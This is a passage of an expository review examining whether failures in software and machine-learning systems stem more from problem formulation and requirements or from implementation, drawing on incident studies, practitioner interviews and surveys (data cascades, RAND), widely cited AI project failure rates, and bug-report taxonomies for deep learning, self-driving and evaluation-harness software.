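Serious failures might come from requirements more often than minor ones do. Lutz's 1993 comparison of safety-related errors with other errors supports this. A plausible explanation is that testing removes the faults that show up in ordinary use but leaves those triggered by combinations of events that nobody foresaw. Lutz and Mikulski quote a 1993 paper by Hecht, who found that rare events were clearly the leading cause of the most severe failures.

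But severity cannot be the whole explanation, because studies restricted to serious events also disagree. In Lutz and Mikulski's study, 25% of critical flight-software anomalies led to new requirements. HSE attributed 44% of its incidents primarily to specification. Prokop judged that 40% of the NASA incidents involved missing code, which includes missing requirements, and that 18% involved traditional programming errors. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements.

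Prokop's list of 55 incidents also allows a rough comparison between fatal and non-fatal ones. Only two of the seven fatal incidents involved missing code, compared with 20 of the other 48. Those two, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes (which Prokop counts as one incident) and the crash landing of a Red Wings airliner, account for 351 of the 403 deaths, or 87%. Without the 737 MAX, missing code accounts for five of the remaining 57 deaths, so whether the worst harm appears to come from missing code depends on a single aircraft type.

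Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers define a requirements problem. In the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, which make the same argument as Leveson, flawed requirements include wrong assumptions about the controlled system and any state or environmental condition that the software does not handle. This definition covers most accidents in which the software ran as its designers intended. Prokop acknowledges that her test for missing code also relies on hindsight. When F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line in 2007, their computers crashed. Extra code would have prevented this, but Prokop asks whether anyone should have been expected to write a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

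The difficulty of foreseeing rare events weakens the argument that better requirements work would be an easy fix. Lutz and Mikulski thought more analysis of these events was worthwhile for critical systems, but they found it hard to see how changes to the requirements process could readily have prevented the anomalies they studied.

### What carries over to machine learning

Some of the mechanisms apply directly to learned systems. The Ariane 5 software had worked on a slower rocket and failed because an assumption that held for that rocket was false for the new one. A hospital that adopts a patient-ranking model from another region takes the same risk if its own patients use emergency care differently. The interface faults Lutz reported resemble the case in which someone renamed a laboratory column without telling the team that ran the ranking.

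The percentages are much less useful. HSE's specification category covers any omission from the stated requirements, and most omissions are unrelated to choosing the wrong problem. If the gravel mill's specification left out what should happen after a power cut, that was a specification error, even though the controller was designed for the right task. None of these studies has a separate category for systems built to solve the wrong problem, so even if the 44% figure were reliable, it would not measure the share of failures due to problem formulation.

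Spacecraft engineers also generally agree on the aim and find out when they have missed it. Everyone involved with the Mars Polar Lander wanted it to land softly, and its loss was obvious. The missing requirements that Lutz and Mikulski found came to light because an operator noticed something unusual and filed a report, but a wrong target variable in a machine-learning system seldom prompts such a report.

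These older systems had written requirements, yet investigators still could not agree on whether the Mars Climate Orbiter's specification had stated the units. Teams that build machine-learning systems rarely have such a complete document, so researchers usually have to ask them where a failure began.

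## Interviews on data cascades in high-stakes projects

Between May and July 2020, researchers at Google interviewed 53 people who were building machine-learning systems for fields such as health care, farming, lending and wildlife conservation. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, reported that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which an early problem with data grows into a larger one later.

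Twenty-three of the participants worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly in Nigeria. More than half worked for start-ups. The researchers chose people for their relevant experience (*purposive sampling*) and also found participants through personal contacts and referrals (*snowball sampling*). Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and covered where the data came from, how the participant judged the data's quality and what happened when it was poor. The researchers could not watch anyone at work because of the pandemic.

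Two researchers read all the material several times and sorted it into categories, which the team refined in discussion. They did not measure how far the coders agreed because they considered the codes part of their process, not its product. Qualitative researchers often take this position, and it suits a study meant to describe a phenomenon. But Sambasivan and colleagues also published percentages calculated from the codes, and nobody can tell how much the percentages would change if other people did the coding.

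### How a cascade develops

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Over time, these cascades lead to *technical debt*, the extra work caused by earlier shortcuts in a system.

One participant in India had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers disputed the predicted locations and told the team that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. A model trained on such records predicts where attacks are recorded, which may differ from where they happen. As with the policing models trained on arrests, testing on held-back records would not reveal the difference. The patrollers were already short of resources, so following the predictions could have concentrated them in some areas and left others open to poachers. If the team had then retrained the model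 on what those patrols found, the new data would have repeated the bias.

In the eye-disease example, developers trained detection models on images free of noise, which helped the models perform well in development. In use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make the models fail. One participant said that technical errors also got through when nobody properly serviced the eye-scanning equipment every 12 months. Testing on equally clean images does not reveal the models' sensitivity to noise, so the problem appears only in the clinic, where a patient the model wrongly clears may go blind.

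Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Teams had no direct measure of data quality, so they relied on measures such as accuracy, which describe the whole system and are available only late in development. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) reports that cascades often start when a team defines and collects its data. That stage includes both formulation and implementation, so a cascade that starts there could come from either.

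### The four types

Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types and reported the share of participants who described each one. The counts in brackets are those shares converted to whole numbers of participants.

| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-world brittleness | 54.7% (29) | 56.5% (13) | 42.9% (6) | 62.5% (10) |
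| Inadequate domain expertise | 43.4% (23) | 47.8% (11) | 57.1% (8) | 25% (4) |
| Conflicting reward systems | 32.1% (17) | 30.4% (7) | 57.1% (8) | 12.5% (2) |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% (11) | 17.4% (4) | 35.7% (5) | 12.5% (2) |

*Physical-world brittleness* means that a model fails because the world differs from its training data or changes after launch. Examples include the eye-disease models, a traffic-violation detector that failed when the weather moved its cameras slightly, and a landslide model that misclassified new houses and roads as landslides.

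*Inadequate domain expertise* means that developers made decisions about data that required more knowledge of a field than they had. Many teams worked with experts, but mostly to collect data or fix problems. The poaching model is the main example. Another participant, who was training a model on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, estimated that 10–15% of those decisions were wrong.

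*Conflicting reward systems* arise when the people who collect the data gain little from doing it well. A wildlife researcher needed location readings every five minutes, but field staff often forgot to change their GPS app from hourly readings. A health worker told the founder of an Indian start-up that her careful data collection had never raised her salary of 3,000 rupees a month. The researchers interviewed only developers, founders and technical leads, so the information about nurses, patrollers and field staff is second-hand. Developers may also notice a partner's carelessness more easily than their own.

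*Poor documentation* led one American robotics team to lose four months of data after collaborators changed the format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team avoided a similar loss because its field notes recorded even the time of a lunch break, which later explained an oddity in the data.

The largest regional difference was in conflicting rewards, which eight of the 14 participants in Africa described, compared with two of the 16 in the US. Most teams in Africa and India had to collect data from scratch with local partners, while American teams mostly used existing sources such as satellite images and public datasets. That probably explains part of the difference, but it fits India less well, where only 30.4% described conflicting rewards. The groups are also small, so one different answer would change any figure for Africa by seven percentage points.

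### Which types concern problem formulation

Of the types of cascade, the one involving domain expertise relates most directly to problem formulation. The insurance team was using past decisions as a proxy for correct ones, and anyone who knew the business well could have questioned that choice before training began. Another participant, who was building a writing tool for students, misjudged whom the system was for by not considering its effects on those from low-income families or with different styles of English. But this type also includes problems that are harder to classify as formulation or implementation, such as taking 90% of the images from one hospital and expecting the model to work everywhere.

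Brittleness mostly concerns the gap between training data and live data. The eye-disease models had a sensible target variable, but the developers wrongly assumed that clinic images would be as clean as the training images. As with the home blood-pressure cuffs, whether this was a specification error or a fault in operation depends on what the maintenance plan required. Landslide models that confuse houses with landslides also have the right target but inadequate data.

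The other two types are organisational. In the GPS app case, the plan for the data was clear but was not followed, so the immediate fault was in implementation. The project's managers had arguably caused it, though, by giving field staff extra work without a reason to care about it. Missing documentation similarly makes a sound plan hard to carry out.

On this sorting, 23 participants described the type closest to problem formulation and 29 described the one about training and live data. The comparison is rough because each type contains mixed cases. The interviews also focused on data, so a team with excellent data but the wrong goal or faulty code might have had no cascade to describe. The study therefore cannot show whether data problems cause more failures than other problems.

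### What the 92% measures

Of the 53 participants, 49 (92%) said they had met at least one cascade, so the 92% is a share of people rather than projects. If each participant had worked on ten projects, and those 49 had each met a cascade in just one, only about 9% of the projects (49 of 530) would have had a cascade. The real share of projects is unknown because the researchers did not count projects.

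*The Data Cascades Practitioner Guide*, a website based on the study, does not make this distinction in its headline, which says that "92% of AI Projects" encounter compounding data problems, but its opening paragraph gives the figure correctly.

To estimate the share of failures caused by data, the researchers would have had to start with a set of failed systems and count how many failed for that reason. Instead, they asked practitioners, who had more than four years' experience on average, about their difficulties with data. The definition of a cascade was so broad that most of these practitioners would be expected to have met one. The consequences ranged from wasted time to harm to the people a system was meant to help. Some cascades ended in abandoned projects, which other interview studies examine directly.

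The percentages for the four types add up to 151% because one person could describe several types. The 53 participants gave 80 descriptions in total. About 45% of participants (24 people) reported two or more cascades. If cascades were counted by type, the 25 people who reported exactly one gave 25 of the descriptions, and those 24 people gave the other 55.

Sambasivan and colleagues also concluded that cascades were largely avoidable, provided teams had outside resources such as money, time, stable regulations and accessible experts. Many of the teams lacked some of these. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, worked closely with domain experts, kept clear records and monitored incoming data. But well-resourced teams may also have had easier problems, so the interviews do not establish that these practices prevented cascades.

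### Later studies of data work

Interviews with developers of newer systems suggest that checking data still has low priority. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 developers of generative AI and ten experts in responsible AI in 2024. They asked about *synthetic data*, which developers generate with one model to train or test another. Developers mostly checked this data by looking through samples, and one said that colleagues did not want to validate it because everything was so urgent. Another had asked a model for safety-test prompts reflecting various stereotypes and found that all the responses were about tacos, because a single example mentioning Mexican food had overridden other instructions. The purpose of the test was sound, so this was an implementation fault.

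Data cascades also occur in organisations that already take data seriously, where neglect is a less convincing explanation. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them working on cars and other safety-critical systems. The researchers found that data defects spread and changed form even in mature development environments, because engineers struggle to trace a defect once a model has absorbed it. One participant called this the "pixel to torque" problem. When a car acts wrongly, engineers cannot easily tell whether the cause was the camera image, the training data or the model's internal workings. Teams could explain their own stage, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

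The same study describes a case much like the poaching records. A team had data on 10,000 car crashes, but the most violent impacts destroy the recording equipment in the vehicle. According to the participant, the missing tenth of crashes accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. More careful collection with the same equipment would not fill that gap. When the team decides what its model is for, it has to recognise that these records cannot represent fatal crashes.

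Closer work with domain experts does not prevent every cascade either. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2025) used 17 interviews and project documents to study eight deployed systems built with close expert involvement. One system, which the researchers call ReadAI, assesses how well children read aloud. Its team formulated the problem well, recognizing that ordinary speech recognition would be unsuitable because it tends to correct the mistakes a reading test has to preserve. But developers and experts then recorded the training data together using noise-cancelling microphones. The model performed poorly in the noisy places where the assessments took place, and the team had to redo its data collection. The failure closely resembles that of the eye-disease models, even though this team had the relevant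 expertise.

Experts can also take part without passing on much of what they know. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a university team building a language model, education experts said their short written answers did not fully express their reasoning about teaching.

Data problems influence how a project is formulated, as well as the later stages towards deployment that the account of cascades follows. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they chose target variables. The data scientists mostly worked with the data they had, and weighed a target's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it required and whether it would work elsewhere. When one target proved too hard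 to predict, they might swap it for another. An investigator could describe the same history as a data cascade or as a formulation fault, as in the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas observed.

Labelling errors may all be called "data" problems, but they can originate in either the specification or its implementation. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of labelling problem from 19 interviews with 20 experts on driver-assistance and self-driving systems. One participant's project used a list of object categories from the US that did not include trams. This was a specification error, because even annotators who followed the list perfectly would have produced labels unsuited to a city with trams. Another participant described annotators marking only a person's face when the requirement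 was to mark the entire head, which is an implementation error. Instructions sometimes changed as they passed from the carmaker to the annotators, and some annotators did not know what the labels were for.

In Saeeda and colleagues' study, two researchers independently coded every transcript and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. This is a clear improvement on the 2021 study's method. The researchers wrongly equate that score with 80% agreement, but kappa discounts agreement by chance, so the raw agreement was probably higher. As with Ranganathan and colleagues' classification of service incidents, a high score does not show that anyone had identified the true causes.

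*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest comparison of data problems with unclear goals. It combines 50 interview and survey papers covering more than 4,758 practitioners. Of these papers, 17 reported problems with data quality, and 17 reported vague problem specifications that made it hard to connect business goals with measures of a model's performance. Seven reported mismatches between training data and live data. The tie is weak evidence that the two problems are equally common, because researchers asked different questions in each study and may not have looked for problems they didn't mention. Nahar and colleagues also excluded difficulties that concerned only data scientists' own work on data and models, so their count may understate data problems.

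## Interviews and surveys on why projects fail

Sambasivan and colleagues asked practitioners about their trouble with data. Other researchers have asked practitioners more broadly why AI projects fail, and people who say that most failures start with the wrong problem often rely on the responses. These responses are mostly about why projects fail, not about harm from systems in use.

### RAND's interviews

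*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024) is a widely quoted report from RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers, some in industry and others in universities, about why AI projects fail. The report treats the two groups separately, which is sensible because academics often saw a project as a success only if it led to a publication.

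The industry interviews yielded five causes. The descriptions below mostly follow *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post that quotes the report at length. The distinction between formulation and implementation in the last column is not RAND's.

| Cause | What it covers | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Misunderstood problems, inflated expectations, shifting priorities, too little time | Either |
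| Data | Too little suitable data, a shortage of data engineers, teams with little knowledge of the field | Either |
| Engineers chasing new technology | Complicated methods where simple ones would do, or tools that solve no real problem for users | Either |
| Underinvestment in infrastructure | Weak systems for managing data and deploying models | Implementation |
| Immature technology | Tasks beyond what AI can do | Mostly formulation |

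The researchers concluded that misunderstandings about a project's purpose were the most common reason for failure. IP Carrier (2024), another blog, quotes their example of managers who ask for a model that sets the price of a product. The managers want the most profitable price, but the team builds a model that finds the best-selling one. If an item costs £6 to make, a shop might sell 1,000 at £7 for a profit of £1,000, or 500 at £10 for a profit of £2,000. A model trained to maximise the number sold would set the price at £7. Better engineering would not fix this, because the model has the wrong target variable.

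RAND's leadership category also includes many problems with how projects are managed. One interviewee said that models often reach users as "50 percent of what they could have been" because managers change priorities or set unrealistic deadlines. Those teams may have been working on the right problem but had too little time to solve it. The category also includes the complaint that managers are unprepared for the cost of acquiring and cleaning data. A project that ran out of money while cleaning its data could therefore be classified under either leadership or data, depending on whether the engineer describing it focused on the budget or the data.

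### The 84% figure

McClure and Gerdau (2026) report in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* that 84% of RAND's industry interviewees cited leadership-driven issues as the primary cause of failure. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* puts the number of industry participants at a little over 50, so the 84% would be somewhat more than 40 engineers.

Later in the same article, the consultants McClure and Gerdau write that 84% of failures trace to leadership. Vyborov (2025), in *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, makes the same change and adds that these failures are "not technical". By the end of his article, he gives 84% as the share of projects that fail. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail* attributes a different claim to RAND, that 84% of business leaders expect AI to have a significant impact on their organisation.

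Like the 92% for data cascades, this figure is a share of people, not of failures. Suppose each of 50 engineers has seen ten projects fail, four because of leadership, three because of data and three because of infrastructure. All 50 could truthfully name leadership as the main cause. A researcher would then report that 100% of engineers blamed leadership, although it caused only 40% of the failures.

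A correct count of leadership failures would still not give the share due to problem formulation, because that category also includes impatience and underfunding. A non-technical failure is also not necessarily a case of choosing the wrong problem. McClure and Gerdau regard only the last of RAND's five causes, immature technology, as a technical limitation, so they class missing data pipelines as an organisational matter. By contrast, ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* lists technical challenges first in its summary of the same report.

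INFORMS's *Asking the Right Questions* (2026), from the professional association for operations research and analytics, cites RAND in support of the claim that analytics failures are not primarily technical. It illustrates the claim with three projects:

- A retailer never deployed its personalisation system because its executives could not agree on what "personalisation" meant.
- A financial firm built a credit model that outperformed the old one, but the project stalled when its actuaries resisted, security rules blocked the team's shared workspace and its sponsor left.
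- Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate in development, but clinics in Thailand had older equipment and worse lighting, and the model could not grade many of their images.

Only the retailer clearly had a formulation problem. The financial firm had a sound target and a good model, and Google's model failed much like the eye-disease models described in Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews.

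### A survey of 188 practitioners

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence on problem formulation in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, because they asked about it separately from leadership. Their survey ran from January to April 2022, and 188 people in 25 countries completed it. The researchers sent it to companies they worked with and shared it on social media, so the sample is not random. Data scientists were the largest group, and the most common level of experience was only one to two years. Most respondents worked on classification or regression, not on large language models.

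The survey divided a project into seven stages: understanding the problem and its requirements, collecting data, pre-processing it, training a model, evaluating it, deploying it and monitoring it. Respondents rated the first stage the most relevant and the most complex. They said pre-processing took slightly more of their effort (18%) than understanding the problem (17%). When the researchers asked what was hardest about defining requirements, 67% chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with the data.

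Kalinowski and colleagues then asked respondents to name, in their own words, the three problems most likely to make a whole project fail. They analysed only the first problem each person gave, which left 139 answers. Difficulty in understanding the problem was the most frequent, followed by poor data quality and trouble managing expectations. This result is the most direct support in these studies for the view that formulation is the leading cause of project failure.

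The ranking still reflects opinions, and it depends on how the answers were coded. The researchers used separate codes for insufficient data, poor quality and difficulty of access when they analyzed the data-collection stage. If they divided the answers about project failure in the same way, each code would look smaller than data problems as a whole. One researcher coded the answers and three others reviewed the codes. This is a weaker check than having the others code the answers independently, because a reviewer may accept a reasonable label that she would not have chosen.

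The published confidence intervals also make the results look more precise than they are. For the 67% who chose managing expectations, the interval runs from 66.6% to 67.0%. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples from their data, and the interval describes the precision of the average across those resamples. The ordinary sampling error for about 170 respondents is much larger:

1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 / 170) ≈ 0.071

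Even with a random sample, the margin would be about seven percentage points either way. Dividing 0.071 by √1000 gives about 0.002, which matches the published interval.

Alves, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, analysed the 72 Brazilian responses separately. These respondents ranked the same stage first for relevance and complexity as the full sample did, but differed on who handles requirements. In Brazil, 61% named data scientists and 50% named project leaders, compared with 55% and 56% in the full sample. The Brazilian percentages have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference may be chance. In either case, data scientists often help to define the problem, so a badly defined problem does not necessarily come from managers.

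### The 80% and 95% figures

Respondents to Kalinowski and colleagues' survey also reported that about 45% of the projects they had worked on had gone into production. People also cite far worse figures, most commonly that 80% of AI projects fail.

RAND researchers wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects. The figure is often credited to RAND, but its researchers did not measure a failure rate. A likely source is *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune newsletter about Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells software for building AI models. It mentions recent, unnamed surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. If so, the 80% figure rests on business leaders' estimates, and nobody can check whom the surveys asked or what "fail" meant.

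Similar figures had already been published. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) quotes a claim by the technology site VentureBeat that 87% of data science projects never reach production, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 80% of analytics insights would fail to deliver business outcomes. Alves and colleagues repeat the 87% figure, although the international survey they took their data from implies about 55%.

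The 95% figure comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes it as the share of pilot projects that delivered no discernible financial benefit. By that definition, a tool that lets a firm's lawyers draft contracts an hour sooner has failed if the firm's costs and income stay the same, even if the tool had the right goal and worked perfectly. According to Fortune, the researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 projects, although the report gives different sample sizes. Fortune points out that NANDA develops protocols for networks of AI agents and so might benefit if companies thought current methods were failing, but it found no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

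McClure and Gerdau collect further figures from 2025 surveys by the consultancy McKinsey and the data company S&P Global. These numbers measure such different things that averaging them or treating them as a trend would be misleading.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | AI pilots with no discernible financial benefit | Fortune, on NANDA's report |
| 87% | Data science projects that never reach production | VentureBeat |
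| 83–92% | Business leaders' estimates of the share of AI projects that fail | Kahn |
| 61% | Organisations reporting no effect of AI on company-wide earnings | McClure and Gerdau, from McKinsey |
| 55% | Respondents' projects that had not gone into production | Kalinowski and colleagues |
| 42% | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production | McClure and Gerdau, from S&P Global |

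None of these figures shows why the projects failed. The 55% may even include projects that were still under way.

### Who gets the blame

Gradient Flow notes that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without managerial roles, so the results may exaggerate the failures of leaders. Engineers see the missed deadlines and changes of direction that come from above, but may overlook questions their own team failed to ask. Executives seem to prefer different explanations. In a survey cited by McClure and Gerdau, 91% of senior data managers at large companies named culture and change management as the main obstacle to using data well, and 9% named technology.

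Sengupta, the head of Aible, blames data scientists for failed projects. He gives the example, reported by Kahn, of a model that predicts which sales prospects will become customers. Its builders judge it by accuracy, so it can score well by selecting only people who are very likely to buy. If the company keeps retraining the model on the few who do buy, the pool of prospects shrinks until the business has too few customers. Sengupta thinks the model should maximise revenue, profit or customer growth instead. His company sells software that selects models by business results, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

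Yet Sengupta and RAND's engineers largely agree about what went wrong. In both the pricing and sales examples, the model optimises the wrong quantity. The engineers call this a leadership failure because managers misstated the goal, whereas Sengupta blames data scientists for caring more about accuracy than about money. Bias in assigning blame therefore matters less to the question of formulation or implementation than it first appears, because people on opposite sides can describe the same formulation fault. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either group's complaints alone.

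Before their meta-summary, Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations and found that data scientists and software engineers had trouble working together on requirements, data, and integrating the model into the product. Requirements are mainly a matter of formulation and integration is mainly a matter of implementation, so poor communication between the two groups is not in itself evidence that failures originate in one or the other.

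Unclear goals may also be a hazard in projects of any kind. *Why AI Projects Fail*, a 2024 journal article, finds that the reasons for AI failures are strikingly similar to those known from new product development, and notes that there is little solid research on AI projects. If new products also fail because they are badly defined, the interviews may be weaker evidence about machine learning than about how companies run projects.

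### Difficulty and harm in use

People tend to remember what was hard, but the hardest stage does not necessarily cause the most failures. Suppose 40 of 100 teams first choose a bad target variable. All 100 teams know that this stage is difficult, so they check their choice with users, and 36 of the 40 correct it before launch. Ten other teams have a data feed that changes format after launch, and none of them notices. Implementation has caused ten failures and formulation four, but all 100 teams could truthfully say that formulation was harder.

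When a database already has a convenient column to use as the target, a team may choose it easily and never discover that it measures the wrong thing.

Kalinowski and colleagues' definition of failure makes such mistakes especially hard to find. They counted a project as failed if it released no product or if the organisation cancelled it for not providing the expected results, so a model that has the wrong target but stays in use for years counts as a success. Respondents also said that fewer than 40% of their models in production had any monitoring. Many builders would therefore have no way of knowing that a released system was failing and could not report the cause in a survey.

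Respondents also described fewer problems with later stages, listing 249 for problem understanding but only 138 for deployment and 112 for monitoring. Deployment may cause less trouble, but fewer than half of the projects got that far, and respondents may have tired of typing answers by the end of the form.

### What insiders know

Interviews are nevertheless the only source of evidence for some failures. The retailer's failure to agree on a meaning for "personalisation" would leave no useful trace in a bug tracker, because the team never had a finished product to debug, or in a database of AI incidents, because nobody was harmed. Project documents may not help either, since 17% of the respondents to Kalinowski and colleagues' survey said that their projects did not document requirements at all. Without interviews, an investigator would see only an unfinished system and might conclude that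 the engineers had failed to build it.

Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a team that spent four years with software developers at a multinational fashion company, watching their work as it happened. Arvind Karunakaran, one of the researchers, traces the shortcomings of in-house AI to very early interactions between developers and other employees. This supports what RAND's engineers said without relying on their memories, although it comes from a single company.

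To estimate how often problem formulation is to blame, researchers would need to select projects without knowing why they failed, and then interview several people on each, because colleagues may disagree about the cause. The data scientist and the business analyst disagreed about the car-loan project, for example. Many studies interview only data scientists, and such a study would have recorded that project as a data failure. The 2026 articles by INFORMS and by McClure and Gerdau rely on earlier studies. Chappidi and Singh's 2026 survey asked practitioners about particular systems, but it produced only 17 cases.

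## Bug reports and operators' incident records

Bug reports and incident records supply far more cases than interviews, and engineers write them close to the failure, so they depend less on memory. Most software projects keep an *issue tracker*, a list where users and developers report problems. Open-source projects usually publish the tracker along with the code changes that fixed each problem. Companies that run online services keep similar records of outages, most of them private. But a fault enters these records only if someone notices it and treats it as a defect in the software.

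### Building a taxonomy of faults

To learn what goes wrong in a kind of software, researchers usually collect bug reports and fixes from many projects, read a sample and label the cause of each bug. In *open coding*, they create the labels as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They then group similar labels into a hierarchy, or taxonomy, and ask developers whether it matches their experience.

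*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) used this method on programs that train neural networks. The researchers chose 564 projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, leaving out tutorials, inactive projects and those with fewer than five contributors. In a trial sample of 100 reports and repairs, 97 were not specific to deep learning, so the researchers kept only items containing at least one of 105 words such as "layer" or "tensor" (an array of numbers). They added widely read questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help.

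At least two researchers labelled each of 1,059 items, and they stopped when a new round produced no new groups. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 examples. The final taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five categories: the model's structure, the shape and format of inputs, training (the largest category), the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming tools.

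The two sources produced very different faults:

| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input to a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of a tool's functions | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of data | 11 | 22 |
| Poorly chosen network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in training data | 1 | 12 |

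Humbatova and colleagues expected this, because developers can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question or opening an issue. An experienced answerer on Stack Overflow told them that the site's questions and the problems of working engineers were "two worlds, completely different worlds". Problems with training data seemed rare in the repositories, but 95% of the 21 other developers the researchers surveyed had encountered them, a higher share than for any other category.

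Even the interviews were about building a network, with questions on training data, model structure and hardware. None of the five categories covers a wrong target variable. The closest fault they include is a badly chosen *loss function*, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. A hospital that cares far more about missed patients than about wasted visits would have this fault if its loss function weighted the two errors equally.

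Researchers still use these categories, for example to sort the faults in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). But categories from one study can fit another study's bugs badly. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) tried to classify bugs with nine root causes from an earlier study, and 72.5% of the machine-learning bugs fitted none of them.

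### Self-driving software

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia, Feng and colleagues examined Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for driving cars. They searched for accepted code changes whose tags or titles contained one of nine words, such as "fix", "bug" or "error". Two researchers independently read each of the 766 changes, and the team identified 499 bugs dating up to July 2019.

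Incorrect algorithms caused 28% of the 499 bugs and incorrect configuration 27%, followed by faulty documentation (10%) and wrongly set variables (9%). Many of these bugs could not have harmed anyone on a road, since more than half of the configuration bugs, for instance, stopped the software from compiling or installing. Only 140 bugs directly affected driving, and just five were explicitly reported as safety or security problems.

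Garcia and colleagues defined root causes as mistakes that "developers make in code", so their 13 categories include none for requirements. Their "data" category covers data structures in the program, not training data.

Some bugs in the algorithm category are probably specification errors. Suppose the developers specified that the car should stop for obstacles in its lane, but never considered a cyclist about to enter that lane. The fix would add many lines to the planning code, and a researcher reading those lines would classify the bug as an incorrect algorithm.

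The location of a repair also doesn't always show where the failure originated, as with the spacecraft's broken solar panel. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often involved several communicating components, even when the fix changed only one file.

### Software that tests models

A much larger study examines *evaluation harnesses*, programs that run a model on a set of test questions and score its answers. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 issues from 57 popular harnesses, including bug reports, feature requests and usage questions. Two researchers labelled 377 issues by hand, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned running an evaluation.

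| Root cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Feature not implemented | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state | 17.2% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a faulty score | 8.3% |
| Change or outage in outside software | 7.6% |
| Configuration error | 7.0% |
| Incompatible computer or software version | 5.2% |
| Design that blocks a needed change | 3.3% |
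| Components that disagree on formats | 3.0% |
| Mishandled memory, processors or files | 2.9% |
| None of these | 1.3% |

The researchers also assigned each issue to one of five stages of an evaluation: provisioning (installation and passwords), specification, execution, assessment (scoring) and reporting. Specification had the most issues, with 41.4%. This stage covers loading the model, the test data and any second model that acts as a judge, so a harness that cannot download its test questions counts as a specification issue even though nobody has chosen the wrong task.

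The largest root cause, missing features, could also be classed as a requirements problem. One user reported that an evaluation crashed when run on several graphics processors. Zhao and colleagues classed this as a missing feature because the harness had no code for dividing a model among processors. Under Leveson's broad definition of flawed requirements, an analyst could call it a missing requirement. Applying that definition throughout would move up to a quarter of the issues from implementation to requirements. The two researchers who labelled issues by hand also agreed less often about causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.76) than about where in the workflow an issue belonged (0.89).

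Implementation faults can be silent too. One widely used library miscalculated *intersection over union*, which measures how well the region a model marks in an image matches the correct region. With TP for correctly marked pixels, FP for wrongly marked ones and FN for missed ones, the formulas are:

intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

what the library calculated = TP / (TP + FN)

If an object covers 100 pixels and a model marks 180, of which 80 are correct, the right score is 80/200 = 0.4, but the library would give 80/100 = 0.8. The program raised no error, and a user found the fault only by comparing its scores with those of another implementation. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could warn users of a fall in scores between runs. Zhao and colleagues infer that some defects never reach the tracker.

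The user who found this fault had a correct formula to compare with, but someone who suspects that the target variable is wrong has no such reference.

### Repository studies that count faulty specifications

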